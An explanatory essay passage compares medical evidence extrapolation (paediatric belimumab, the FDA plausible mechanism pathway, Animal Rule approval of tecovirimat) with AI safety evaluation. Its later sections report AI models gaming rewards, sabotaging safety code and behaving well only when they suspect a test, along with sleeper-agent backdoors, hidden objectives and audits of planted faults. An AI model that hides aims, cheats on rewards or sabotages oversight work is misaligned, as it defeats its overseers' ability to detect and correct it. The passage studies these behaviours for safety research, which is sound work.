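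Brunner, Abud-Mendoza and colleagues (2020), in *Safety and efficacy of intravenous belimumab in children with systemic lupus erythematosus*, studied patients aged 5 to 17, giving 53 the drug and 40 a placebo on top of their usual treatment. After a year, 52.8% of the belimumab group and 43.6% of the placebo group had responded by the main measure, which came from adult trials. The odds of responding were about one and a half times as high on the drug (odds ratio 1.49), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 3.46, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The investigators had known from the start that they could not recruit enough children for a conclusive result.

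Children and adults had very similar exposure to belimumab. The average peak level was 325 micrograms per millilitre in children and 313 in adults, and the average lowest level was 56.2 in children and 55.6 in adults. Serious adverse events were less common on belimumab than on placebo (17% against 35%).

The FDA's statisticians then borrowed from the adult trials with a mixture prior. *Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children* (Pottackal, Travis and colleagues, 2019) describes one part of the prior as the adult effect and the other as a sceptical view of the drug. The statisticians varied the weight on the adult part and found the tipping point at 55%. Anyone at least 55% confident beforehand that the adult effect applied to children should afterwards have been at least 97.5% confident that the drug helped them. The agency judged 55% reasonable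 and approved belimumab in 2019 as the first treatment specifically for children with lupus.

There are reasons to be cautious about this analysis. The statisticians devised it after the trial, so they knew the trial's result when they judged what weight was reasonable. Lupus also tends to be more severe in children, with more damage to the kidneys and nervous system, which weakens the case that the disease is similar in children and adults. And only 13 of the 93 patients were under 12, so the trial provides little evidence about young children.

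Other results from the trial favoured the drug. By one measure designed for children, 60.4% responded on belimumab and 35.0% on placebo, and the interval for the odds ratio, 1.15 to 6.54, excluded 1. Brunner and colleagues also found fewer severe flare-ups on the drug. Together with the matching blood levels, these results make the approval look sound, even though the main result on its own was inconclusive.

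The FDA has not applied the same reasoning to every lupus drug. In *Drug Development in Pediatric Systemic Lupus Erythematosus (Childhood-Onset SLE)*, slides for a July 2026 workshop, Gotschlich (2026) asked whether researchers could resolve the uncertainty about how lupus differs between adults and children. Previous programmes for childhood lupus have had to include efficacy studies. By contrast, the agency has used extrapolation to approve four products for one form of juvenile arthritis and eleven for another. In 2022 it also extended belimumab's approval to children with lupus of the kidneys, using efficacy evidence from adults and safety evidence from the children in the earlier trial.

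### AI tested on adults and used by children

The same question arises with medical imaging software trained on images of adults. An infant's heart normally takes up more of the width of the chest than an adult's, so such software might report a healthy infant's heart as enlarged when it analyses an X-ray.

Software that reads X-rays is much easier to check in children than a drug is. Hospitals keep X-rays of children whom doctors have already diagnosed, and a developer can run the software on those images without affecting anybody's treatment. The developer then doesn't have to extrapolate from adults, only from the stored images to future patients. The check depends on the recorded diagnoses being right, though, and the lacosamide recordings show how far expert readers can disagree about very young children. The check also doesn't show what doctors do with the software's reports.

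Extrapolation is harder for chatbots, because the effect on the user is what matters. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot's safeguards with adults and finds that it recognises most messages about suicide, refuses to describe methods and suggests a helpline. Teenagers then start using it. E11A was not written for chatbots, but its three comparisons show where the adult evidence might carry over.

The counterpart of the disease is the crisis that the safeguards are meant to deal with. Researchers can use existing clinical records, without involving a chatbot, to compare the causes, course, warning signs and language of suicidal crises in teenagers and adults. As with heart failure, the two may be only partly similar. A 15-year-old and a 45-year-old would probably ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in much the same way, but a remark about a humiliation at school may be a warning sign that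 adult testers never produced.

Response to treatment also has a clear counterpart in what the user does after the safeguard acts. A teenager who sees a helpline number may be less likely than an adult to call it, for fear that a parent will find out. E11A allows companies to use evidence on other treatments for the same disease, so studies of how teenagers use human-run helplines would be relevant. They wouldn't be conclusive, because teenagers may respond differently to advice from a chatbot.

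Drug pharmacology has no clear counterpart in chatbot use. A milligram of belimumab is the same substance for every patient, and a blood test shows how much of it is in the body. The content of an hour with a chatbot varies, because the model's replies depend on what the user writes. A developer can count messages or minutes, but there is no reason to expect that equal minutes will have equal effects on a lonely teenager and on an adult who wants help with a tax return. Developers therefore can't match children's exposure to adults', which is the step that allowed the FDA to replace efficacy trials of seizure drugs in children with blood samples.

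The developer has one advantage over a drug company. It can read every reply the model gives, and it can use simulated teenagers to test replies to messages written in a teenager's style without involving a child. These tests show what the chatbot would say to a child, but not how its replies would affect the child.

In principle, an analyst could borrow from a large study of adults to supplement a small study of teenagers. The analyst would have to justify the weight given to the adult data without evidence of matching exposures, which was an important part of the case for belimumab. If the developer had updated the model since the adult study, the analyst would also be extrapolating from one model to another.

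For some safeguards, there is no evidence from adults to extrapolate from. Parental alerts exist only for minors, so tests with adult users could not have revealed the failure that the Youth AI Safety Institute found in ChatGPT's teen mode. Testers had to look for it under conditions specific to minors, just as researchers had to look for the effect of corticosteroids on growth in children.

For treatments, EMA strongly recommends including adolescents in adult trials, or studying them in parallel, when the two groups are similar enough. Trials of mental-health chatbots could do the same where teenagers stand to benefit, although the Woebot and Sona studies described earlier admitted only adults. A cautious investigator would start with the oldest teenagers and work down. Brunner and colleagues did this with belimumab, starting with a dozen patients aged 12 to 17 and admitting younger children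 only after blood tests showed that exposure to the drug was similar to that in adults. A chatbot trial would need some other measurement for deciding when it was safe to move to a younger group.

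## Judging from mechanism when there are few cases or none

The FDA could borrow evidence from adults for belimumab because nearly 1,700 adults had taken part in its two main trials. Some genetic diseases have only a few dozen known patients, and a mutation may be unique to one of them, so there is no larger group to borrow from. Regulators then have to rely on what they know about how the disease and the treatment work, and on results from the few patients doctors can treat. Some AI researchers similarly hope to understand the computation inside a model well enough to estimate the risk of catastrophes that no test has ever triggered.

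### Trials without a control group

In a *single-arm trial*, every patient gets the treatment. To estimate what would have happened without it, investigators use an *external control*, often the medical records of untreated patients. These records show the disease's *natural history*, which is its course without treatment.

A handful of patients can be convincing if the disease almost never improves by itself. Suppose none of the 20 untreated patients on record got better. By the rule of three, as many as 15% of patients might still improve spontaneously, so one treated patient's recovery could easily be luck. The chance that three out of three would recover by luck is at most about 0.15³, or 0.3%. But if 40% of untreated patients improve for a while, three out of three will improve about 6% of the time on a useless drug.

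This arithmetic assumes that the treated patients are like the ones in the records, but without randomisation they may differ in many ways. Families who can travel to a specialist hospital may also give better care at home. Old records reflect old standards of care. Everyone in a single-arm trial knows that the patient is getting the drug, which can influence any score that depends on judgement or effort.

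Another bias, *regression to the mean*, arises because people tend to join trials when they are at their worst. If a symptom score fluctuates around a stable level for each patient, then

expected next score = average + r × (first score − average)

where r is the correlation between one reading and the next. Say the average is 50, r is 0.6 and higher scores are worse. Patients who enrol with a score of 70 will average 62 at their next visit, so a trial that used the first reading as its baseline would record an 8-point improvement from a drug that did nothing.

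The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft guideline on treatments for very small groups, recommends observing patients for a period before treatment. In the example, readings from that period would already average 62, so the false improvement would disappear. The guideline also recommends that investigators set their analysis plan in advance and measure roughly the same outcomes as the natural history studies did. The FDA may accept a comparison with the patient's own earlier condition if the effect is dramatic, follows quickly after treatment and is unlikely to have happened on its own. For diseases that worsen slowly, it will probably want a robust external control.

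### A treatment made for one infant

KJ Muldoon was born with severe CPS1 deficiency. CPS1 is a liver enzyme that helps convert ammonia, a waste product from protein, into urea. Without it, ammonia builds up and can damage the brain. A team in Philadelphia made a gene-editing treatment for KJ's particular mutation, Penn Medicine announced in May 2025 (*World's first patient treated with personalized CRISPR gene editing therapy*). The treatment was a *base editor*, which changes a single letter of DNA. Tiny fat particles carried it to his liver. The FDA took just a week to allow its use in this one patient, according to Katten's *Unlocking Bespoke Product Approvals*.

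KJ had infusions at about seven and eight months of age, and a third later. In the seven weeks after the first, he tolerated more protein in his diet, and his doctors halved his dose of the drug that removed excess nitrogen. He also caught viral infections, which often set off an ammonia crisis in children with this disease, but he had no serious adverse events. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, a review, describes his case as a single-patient experience and not evidence that the treatment works in general.

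KJ's survival is weak evidence that the treatment worked. An estimated half of patients with severe CPS1 deficiency die in early infancy, but KJ was about seven months old at his first infusion and had lived through much of the most dangerous period. Comparing him with all babies born with the disease would credit the treatment with months he survived without it, an error epidemiologists call *immortal time bias*. The changes in his diet and medication are better evidence because they came soon after treatment, although the doctors who made them knew what he had received.

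The mechanism adds a lot to this, because doctors knew which mutation KJ had, what the missing enzyme does and what the editor was designed to change. The weakest part was the evidence that the editor had reached its target. According to Fierce Biotech's *Prasad, Makary unveil new FDA path for accelerating custom gene editing therapies*, the FDA relied on mouse models in which 42% of liver cells were successfully edited. So even with a well-understood mechanism, regulators had to extrapolate from mice to a child.

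### The plausible mechanism pathway

Two FDA leaders turned the case into a general proposal in November 2025. *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (Prasad and Makary, 2025) sets out five conditions, and the agency largely repeated them in its draft guideline of February 2026.

| Condition | Evidence in KJ's case |
|---|---|
| A specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly causes the disease | A mutation that disables the CPS1 enzyme |
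| The treatment targets that abnormality or something close to it in the causal chain | A base editor designed for his mutation |
| Researchers know the course of the disease in untreated patients | Estimated 50% mortality in early infancy |
| Tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target | Edited liver cells in mice |
| The patient's condition or the course of the disease improves | More protein and less medication |

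According to a summary by Becaris Publishing, the original article required data strong enough to rule out regression to the mean, and excluded treatments that act far downstream of the cause, such as corticosteroids. The February draft seems somewhat looser on the second point, because it allows treatments aimed at a "well-characterized downstream or compensatory mechanism" if the reasoning behind them is clear. This change matters because a longer chain between the treatment's target and the disease gives the reasoning more places to fail.

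A company must still meet the legal standard for approval, "substantial evidence of effectiveness", which the FDA expects to come from one well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. The first study in humans may also be the main one, and the company has to explain why it can't run a randomised trial. The confirmatory evidence can come from the laboratory, including the experiments that justified treating people. A company might therefore use the same cell or mouse results twice, which would not make them stronger evidence.

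Because so few patients will have taken the treatment, the FDA expects to know little about its safety at approval and will probably require the company to keep collecting data. It also accepts that doctors might reasonably continue a treatment that has seriously injured a patient's liver if the disease is rapidly fatal, the patient is benefiting and the injury is manageable.

The pathway was still a set of non-binding drafts in late 2026. After the February guideline, FDA published *Safety Assessment of Genome Editing in Human Gene Therapy Products* (2026), on DNA sequencing as a safety test, in April and *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in the Development of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2026) in June. It published *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026) on 27 October, with comments due a month later.

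The October draft covers what happens after the first approval. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes it as a framework for treatments that help different subsets of patients with the same disease. A gene editor's guide RNA directs it to the right place in the DNA. A company could define in advance how far the guide may vary, then add new versions for other mutations in the same gene. According to *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a summary by the Michigan trade association MichBio, a new version within those limits would count as a manufacturing change and could rest on the existing clinical evidence and laboratory tests, without a new trial. The company would still have to test each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits elsewhere in the DNA.

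This extrapolates from patients with one mutation to patients with another. It has better grounds than most extrapolation because the versions share a delivery system and restore the same gene, and laboratory tests can check the part that differs. But as MichBio points out, the draft does not automatically establish that laboratory findings predict how patients will do.

### Elevidys

Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta Therapeutics, shows how a sensible mechanism can mislead. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres, and gradually lose the ability to walk. The full dystrophin gene is too large for the virus that delivers the treatment, so Elevidys carries instructions for a shortened version of the protein, micro-dystrophin.

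In June 2023 the FDA granted the treatment accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could still walk. Accelerated approval can rest on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, here the amount of micro-dystrophin in the muscles. EMBARK, a randomised trial of 125 boys, then tested the benefit itself. After a year, treated boys scored 0.65 points better than boys on placebo on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time taken to stand up from the floor, favoured the drug. The treatment had produced the shortened protein as intended, but it was unclear how much the protein helped.

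In June 2024 the FDA nevertheless widened the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk, after a senior official overruled the agency's reviewers. In 2025 two teenage boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. That November the FDA limited the approval to patients who can walk and added its most prominent type of warning to the label, about liver injury and liver failure.

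The dose depends on body weight, so a teenager receives much more virus in total than a five-year-old, which may have contributed to the deaths. The treatment was expected to help by acting on the muscles, but it did harm by damaging the liver. Knowing how a treatment is supposed to work may reveal very little about its other effects, as the antiarrhythmic drugs had shown decades earlier. E11A's rule that companies must justify extrapolating safety separately from efficacy would have been worth applying here too.

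### Estimating catastrophe from a model's internals

A language model turns its input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, from the previous layer's list, and the developer can record every activation exactly. In *interpretability*, the AI counterpart of reasoning from mechanism, researchers try to work out what the activations represent and how they produce the model's behaviour.

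The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, proposes in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* using a model's internals to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output, even if nobody can find an input that triggers one. The proposal responds to weaknesses in *adversarial training*, in which testers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer do. Users may still find inputs that the testers missed, perhaps by searching harder. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training.

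Forecasting from near misses, which Jones and colleagues tried, extrapolates from the probabilities of bad replies to test queries. The Alignment Research Center would instead follow a whole distribution of inputs through the network. Call the model M, and suppose there is a detector C, itself a neural network, that outputs 1 if the model's action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

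P(C(M(x)) = 1), for inputs x drawn from a distribution D

1. Join M and C into one larger network.
2. Describe D mathematically, so that it covers far more inputs than anyone could list.
3. Calculate approximately how the first layer's activations would be distributed for inputs from D. Use the result to do the same for the second layer, and so on.
4. At the last layer, read off the probability of a 1.

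The simplest version approximates the activations at each layer by a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, tracking only their averages and how they vary together. Suppose the detector computes a danger score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reports a catastrophe when the score exceeds 6. By assuming the score follows a bell curve, the analyst can estimate the chance of this at about one in a billion without having seen any score above 6.

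The true distribution may not be a bell curve. If one input in a million contains a trigger that sends the score to 10, the real risk is about a thousand times the estimate. Yet the trigger increases the variance of the score by only about 0.01%, so a bell curve fitted to the scores would look almost the same with or without it.

A second version describes the activations as a sum of *features*, patterns that may correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers usually find features by training another network on a sample of activations, but a sample without catastrophic inputs may not reveal the features that matter. The Alignment Research Center therefore calculates mathematically how well the features fit the whole distribution, rather than a sample. This method still favours features that explain ordinary behaviour. A "lethality" feature, for example, might be crucial for predicting a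 catastrophe but almost useless for describing a typical conversation. How to make the method give enough weight to such features was an open question.

The method also depends heavily on assumptions about independence. In the center's example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 features are active at once. If each is active for one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one input in 10,000 is a kind of request that activates all 20, the probability is at least 10⁻⁴. Each feature can be active equally often in both cases, so the analyst also has to understand what makes the features active together.

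The Alignment Research Center argues that even rough estimates could expose a model that only pretends to be harmless. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for the real world and act on its actual aims, perhaps too rarely for testers to see it. A harmless model would almost never take a catastrophic action by chance, because such actions are complex. So the estimate would only have to distinguish a very small probability from a far smaller one. This is a good reason not to demand precision, but an error like the one in the 20-feature example could hide the very difference the estimate is meant to find.

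The proposal was at an early stage. In the Alignment Research Center's experiments, its methods had not beaten *importance sampling*, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause trouble and then corrects for the oversampling. The center also did not know how to build a detector that would have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and still allow for a useful model that almost never set it off. Without such a detector, even a perfect calculation would not give the probability of a catastrophe.

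### Internal evidence before a release

Anthropic used interpretability for a more modest purpose before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, examining the model's activations as part of its safety assessment. The model behaved well in most tests, but its responses often included remarks that this seemed to be a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use.

Anthropic's researchers identified activation patterns linked to this evaluation awareness and suppressed them during behavioural tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, though the rate stayed fairly low. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising a test. The evidence is stronger than a correlation because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw its behaviour change.

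The experiment gives much less assurance about how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real. Suppressing a pattern may disturb other computations, which could cause some of the extra misbehaviour. The model might also represent the same suspicion in another form the researchers did not find. They tested one link in a causal chain, whereas a doctor who treats CPS1 deficiency knows most of the chain from the gene to the symptoms.

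### Checking that the fault is gone

AI developers are better placed than doctors to meet one of the FDA's five conditions. A doctor can't observe the same child both with and without treatment, so has to estimate the missing outcome from other children's records, which can introduce bias because the children differ. A developer can keep a copy of the model from before a repair and run both versions on the same inputs, which avoids that bias and removes the need for an external control.

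The conditions about the cause are much harder to meet for a language model. KJ's doctors could point to an error in his DNA and knew what the normal sequence looked like. If a model deceives its users, the developer usually doesn't know which of its billions of *weights*, the numbers set during training, are responsible. The cause may be spread across many of them, and there is no correct version to compare them with.

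Confirming the repair is even harder. After editing cells, a laboratory can sequence the DNA to check for the intended change and look for unintended ones. After retraining a model, the developer can list every weight that changed, which is a more complete record than sequencing gives. But nobody can generally tell from that list whether the model has lost the tendency to deceive or only learned to hide it. The developer has to go back to testing behaviour, which the internal evidence was supposed to improve on. Researchers can partly get around this problem by deliberately planting a known fault in a model, because they then know what a detection method should find.

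## Testing on animals and on deliberately misaligned models

Doctors can't infect volunteers with smallpox to test a drug, so they infect monkeys with a related virus. AI researchers do something similar when they plant known faults in models. Both groups deliberately create a problem in a subject they are allowed to harm, and the value of the result depends on how closely that problem resembles the real one.

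### The Animal Rule

In May 2002, the FDA published the Animal Rule, which lets the agency approve a drug using animal trials as the main evidence that it works, if the results show the drug is "reasonably likely to produce clinical benefit in humans". According to the FDA's *Animal Rule Summary*, the rule covers only treatments for serious conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. It applies only if exposing volunteers would be unethical, trials during real outbreaks or accidents are not feasible, and no other route to approval is open. The company must still show in people that the drug is safe.

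The animal evidence has to meet four criteria:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as humans do, or in a single species that is already known to be a good model.
3. The animal trials measure something clearly related to the benefit that patients need, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
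4. Data from animals and humans on how the body handles the drug, and how the drug acts, allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

The first two criteria require much the same comparison of mechanisms that Steel recommends. The third guards against misleading surrogates, such as the extra heartbeats that antiarrhythmic drugs suppressed.

The FDA's guidance *Product Development Under the Animal Rule* (2015) says it is usually easy to decide whether deliberate exposure would be unethical. Whether human trials are feasible is harder to judge and can change, as it did when an international effort made trials possible during the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic. The guidance also encourages companies to test the drug against a related human disease where ordinary trials are possible. For example, the FDA approved the antibiotic levofloxacin for plague after a trial in African green monkeys,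 with support from the drug's record against other pneumonias in humans.

Approval requires the company to study the drug in patients if that ever becomes feasible and ethical, and patients should receive a notice that the evidence of benefit came from animals alone. The FDA can also restrict how doctors use the drug.

### From a monkey's dose to a human one

Because a drug company can't try several doses of a smallpox drug on smallpox patients, it chooses the human dose by matching blood levels between animals and people, much as it would when extrapolating from adults to children. It infects animals, gives each group a different dose and finds the lowest one that protects nearly all of them. It then measures the drug in the blood of the animals given that dose and looks for a human dose that produces at least the same level in healthy volunteers.

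Tecovirimat, an antiviral drug, followed this route. Investigators gave infected monkeys daily doses of 3, 10, 30 or 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to *A Glance at the Development and Patent Literature of Tecovirimat*. *Epidemiology, Pathogenesis, and Treatment Options of Monkeypox* reports that the lowest dose that kept 90% of animals alive was 10 milligrams per kilogram in monkeys and 40 in rabbits. Scaling the monkey dose by weight alone would give a 70-kilogram adult 700 milligrams a day, but 400 milligrams was enough to match the drug levels in the monkeys' blood. The approved dose is 600 milligrams twice a day, which leaves a margin above that amount.

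The method can fail if sick people absorb less of the drug than healthy volunteers do, or if the level that saves a monkey is too low to help a person.

### Approval without a patient

Smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories, but governments fear that somebody could use it as a weapon. In July 2018 the FDA approved tecovirimat, the first drug for the disease. Mondaq's *USFDA approves TPOXX the first drug for the treatment of smallpox* lists four main trials in monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and two in rabbits infected with rabbitpox virus. The drug reduced deaths and the amount of virus. More than 700 healthy volunteers had taken it with no serious adverse events linked to it.

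None of the six trials used the smallpox virus itself. A double-blind experiment on 18 macaques, described in *Smallpox lesion characterization in placebo-treated and tecovirimat-treated macaques*, had used it, but monkeys are not a natural host for smallpox. The case for the drug therefore depended on extrapolating from monkeys to people and from related viruses to smallpox. The reason for extrapolating between viruses was that tecovirimat blocks a protein that this family of viruses shares and needs to spread through the body.

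By early 2025 the US government had spent more than $600 million on 1.5 million doses of the drug, according to Medical Brief's *Japan approves mpox drug that failed two efficacy trials*. The European Union and the United Kingdom had also approved it in 2022, for uses including smallpox and mpox, the human disease caused by monkeypox virus.

### PALM007 and STOMP

Mpox spread around the world in 2022, which made it possible to test the extrapolation from monkeys to people. In January 2023, the FDA ruled out the Animal Rule for mpox drugs because human trials had become ethical and feasible (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA issues draft guidance on mpox drug development*).

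Two large randomised trials compared tecovirimat with a placebo. PALM007 took place in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where patients had clade I mpox, the more severe type. STOMP enrolled adults with the milder clade II in seven countries.

| | PALM007 | STOMP |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given tecovirimat / placebo | 295 / 302 | 275 / 137 |
| Median time since first symptoms | 6 days | 8 days |
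| Main endpoint | Time until the skin lesions resolved | Time until skin and mucosal lesions resolved |
| Result (tecovirimat against placebo) | Median of 7 days against 8 | 83% against 84% resolved by day 29 |
| Relative rate of recovery (95% interval) | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.31) | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) |

A relative rate above 1 favours the drug. Both intervals include 1, so neither trial showed a benefit.

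The patients in PALM007 were quite ill. CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*, from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that 65% had more than 100 lesions and nearly two-thirds were children. Five patients died in each group. The dosing step had also gone partly wrong, because 35% of patients had blood levels of the drug below the minimum thought to be effective. But patients with higher levels did not heal faster, so underdosing probably doesn't explain the result.

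STOMP's main result was based on the 336 of 412 patients who had confirmed mpox and active lesions. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports no substantial difference in pain or in clearance of the virus. The trial provides little evidence about severe disease because patients with severe mpox all received the drug without randomisation, as did children, pregnant women and people with badly weakened immune systems (NIAID, *Tecovirimat Is Safe but Ineffective as Treatment for Clade II Mpox*, 2025). The randomised patients had a median of nine lesions. Investigators stopped enrolment early after an interim analysis showed that the drug was not working in this group.

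*Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* reports that two further randomised trials also found no benefit. Meanwhile, more than 7,000 people had received tecovirimat outside trials through a US access programme. Jason Zucker, who co-led STOMP, told his university's news service, CUIMC News, in *An Antiviral Drug for Smallpox Didn't Help Patients with Mpox. What's Next?* that enrolling those patients in a trial would have produced an answer sooner.

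### Did the monkeys mislead?

Zucker concludes that "we have no reason to think it would work for smallpox", because the drug failed against mpox and the two viruses are so similar. Medical Brief reports that Timothy Wilkin, who chaired STOMP, told *Science* that the FDA should reconsider the drug's approval for smallpox. The FDA replied that a failure to speed healing in mpox does not mean the drug will fail against smallpox. SIGA argues that the monkey studies accurately reproduce how smallpox causes disease and kills.

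The two sides are partly discussing different endpoints. The monkey trials measured survival of an infection that killed most untreated animals, while the human trials measured how fast lesions healed in people who nearly all survived. PALM007 had only five deaths in each group, too few to show whether the drug saves lives. By my calculation, a trial would need about 5,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that halved a death rate of 1.7%.

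Treatment also started later in the human trials than in one monkey study that EMA cites. In that study, 83% of animals survived if treatment began four days after infection and 50% if it began six days after, while every untreated animal died. Patients in the human trials started treatment an average of six to nine days after their first symptoms, so even more time had passed since infection.

Rössler, Aid and colleagues tested this explanation directly in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques* (2026). They injected 32 macaques with a clade II virus, left eight untreated and started the drug in the others on day 2, 5 or 9. Early treatment greatly reduced lesions and virus. Treatment from day 9, four days after lesions first appeared, had almost no effect. Even in the monkeys that clearly benefited, the remaining lesions took as long to heal as in untreated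 animals, which suggests that healing time was a poor endpoint for both human trials.

SIGA paid for this study, its employees helped design it, and the staff who counted the lesions knew which animals had received the drug. Still, the timing argument had support before the trials failed, because the earlier monkey studies had already shown that delay mattered. There is also a weak hint of this in PALM007, where the relative rate of recovery was 1.16 in patients treated within a week of their first symptoms and 1.00 in the rest, but chance could easily explain the difference.

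The timing argument also raises a problem for the smallpox stockpile, because many patients in an outbreak would reach a doctor only after the rash appeared, when the drug might be too late for them as well. It would make more sense to give the drug to people who had just been exposed, or who had a fever after contact with a known case. The animal evidence supports that use much better than treating established disease.

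I don't think the FDA can dismiss the mpox trials altogether. Under its own guidance, success against a related human disease counts as supporting evidence when the drug acts on a pathway common to both diseases, so failure against such a disease should count as evidence against the drug. How much it should count depends on how likely an effective smallpox drug would be to fail these trials.

Suppose an official was 80% confident that tecovirimat works against smallpox, and thinks a useless drug would fail the mpox trials 95% of the time. The failed trials should lower that confidence to 63% if late treatment and mild disease would make even a good smallpox drug fail 40% of the time, or to 30% if a good drug would fail only 10% of the time. The FDA's view is closer to the first case, and Zucker's is close to the second. The macaque results favour the first case, but the macaques were injected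 with a large dose of virus, and their disease develops faster than a natural infection.

In March 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox but kept its approval for smallpox. The European Commission made this binding in May, according to EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA*. This seems right to me. The drug is safe and an emergency would leave few alternatives, so even a 30% chance that it works would justify keeping it. That chance would not justify relying on the drug, and Wilkin said he "would not feel comfortable counting on its efficacy".

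If smallpox returns, the company has to help run a trial. Under a 2022 letter from FDA, the trial would compare tecovirimat, another antiviral, brincidofovir, and the two together. FDA also approved brincidofovir for smallpox under the Animal Rule. If patients on each drug did equally well, investigators would not know whether both drugs worked or neither did. A placebo group would resolve this, but few doctors would give placebos to people with smallpox while two approved drugs were in the stockpile.

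### Testing the tools instead of the model

AI developers face a similar problem with hidden faults. Suppose a model behaves well in every test because it is waiting for an opportunity to do something dangerous. Developers can't safely give it that opportunity, and if an audit finds nothing, the auditors may simply have missed the fault.

One response is for the developer to test how well auditors and safety methods work on cases where somebody knows the answer, rather than testing directly whether a particular model is safe. Some AI safety researchers call these cases *testbeds*, which are problems that resemble making a model safe but are much easier to grade. They borrowed the word from aerospace engineers, who try out rocket parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before launch.

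One kind of testbed is an *auditing game*. One team trains a deliberately misaligned model, called a *model organism* after the animals used in biology. Another team, which isn't told what is wrong with the model, tries to find out. Other testbeds check whether developers can control how a model generalises. For example, researchers might train a model to follow instructions whose results a ten-year-old could check, then see whether it also follows instructions that only an expert could check. If their methods fail there, they have little reason to trust them on tasks that no human can check.

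The detection rate from an auditing game can help a developer estimate the chance that a real model has a hidden fault. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a serious one. Its auditors catch 80% of planted faults and never raise a false alarm. The estimate depends on how often they would catch faults that arise naturally, which the game does not measure. If that rate is also 80%, finding nothing in the new model lowers the chance of a fault to about 5%. If it is only 30%, the chance falls only to about 15%.

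A testbed can also measure the wrong skill. In one benchmark for finding planted triggers, most of the triggers happened to be simple patterns, so a method that searched for simple patterns scored well, though it would not necessarily find a complicated one. Testing drugs in two species offers some protection against this, and AI researchers can do the same by varying the faults and how they plant them.

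### What auditors have found

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran an early auditing game. They trained a model to get high scores from the automated system that rates replies during training, including by exploiting that system's errors, and to conceal this aim. The model also exploited errors it had read about but never practised exploiting, so it seemed to have learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

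Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models, and worrying for outside evaluators, who often don't. But four teams and one model are a small sample, and the training data contained documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit, which might not be the case for a fault that arose naturally.

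Human audits are also slow. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI investigator. It found the model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers far more cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty or excessive deference to the user. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator found the behaviours more easily in models trained on documents describing them than in models trained on examples of them. Further training against disclosure made the behaviours harder to find.

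An audit's success rate on a deliberately misaligned model depends partly on how the fault was planted. Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the investigator find more faults, so a developer has to test the whole audit as well as its parts.

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its cue more precisely. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

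### Planted and natural faults

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training and found that the subject of the training was visible in the model's internal activity even when it processed unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened these traces. An auditing tool might therefore do well by detecting the recent training instead of the fault, in which case it would do worse on a fault that had developed gradually among everything else the model learned.

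Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers often train models to hide planted faults, as with the AuditBench models, while a natural fault may be crude and easy to trigger. A low score in an auditing game therefore does not prove that auditors would miss most real faults.

Some researchers try to let the fault develop by itself. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some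 of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

This is closer to a natural infection than to an injection of virus, although the researchers still supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. The method is more realistic, but the researchers no longer know exactly what the fault is. An auditor who reports a second hidden aim might be mistaken or might have found something the researchers missed.

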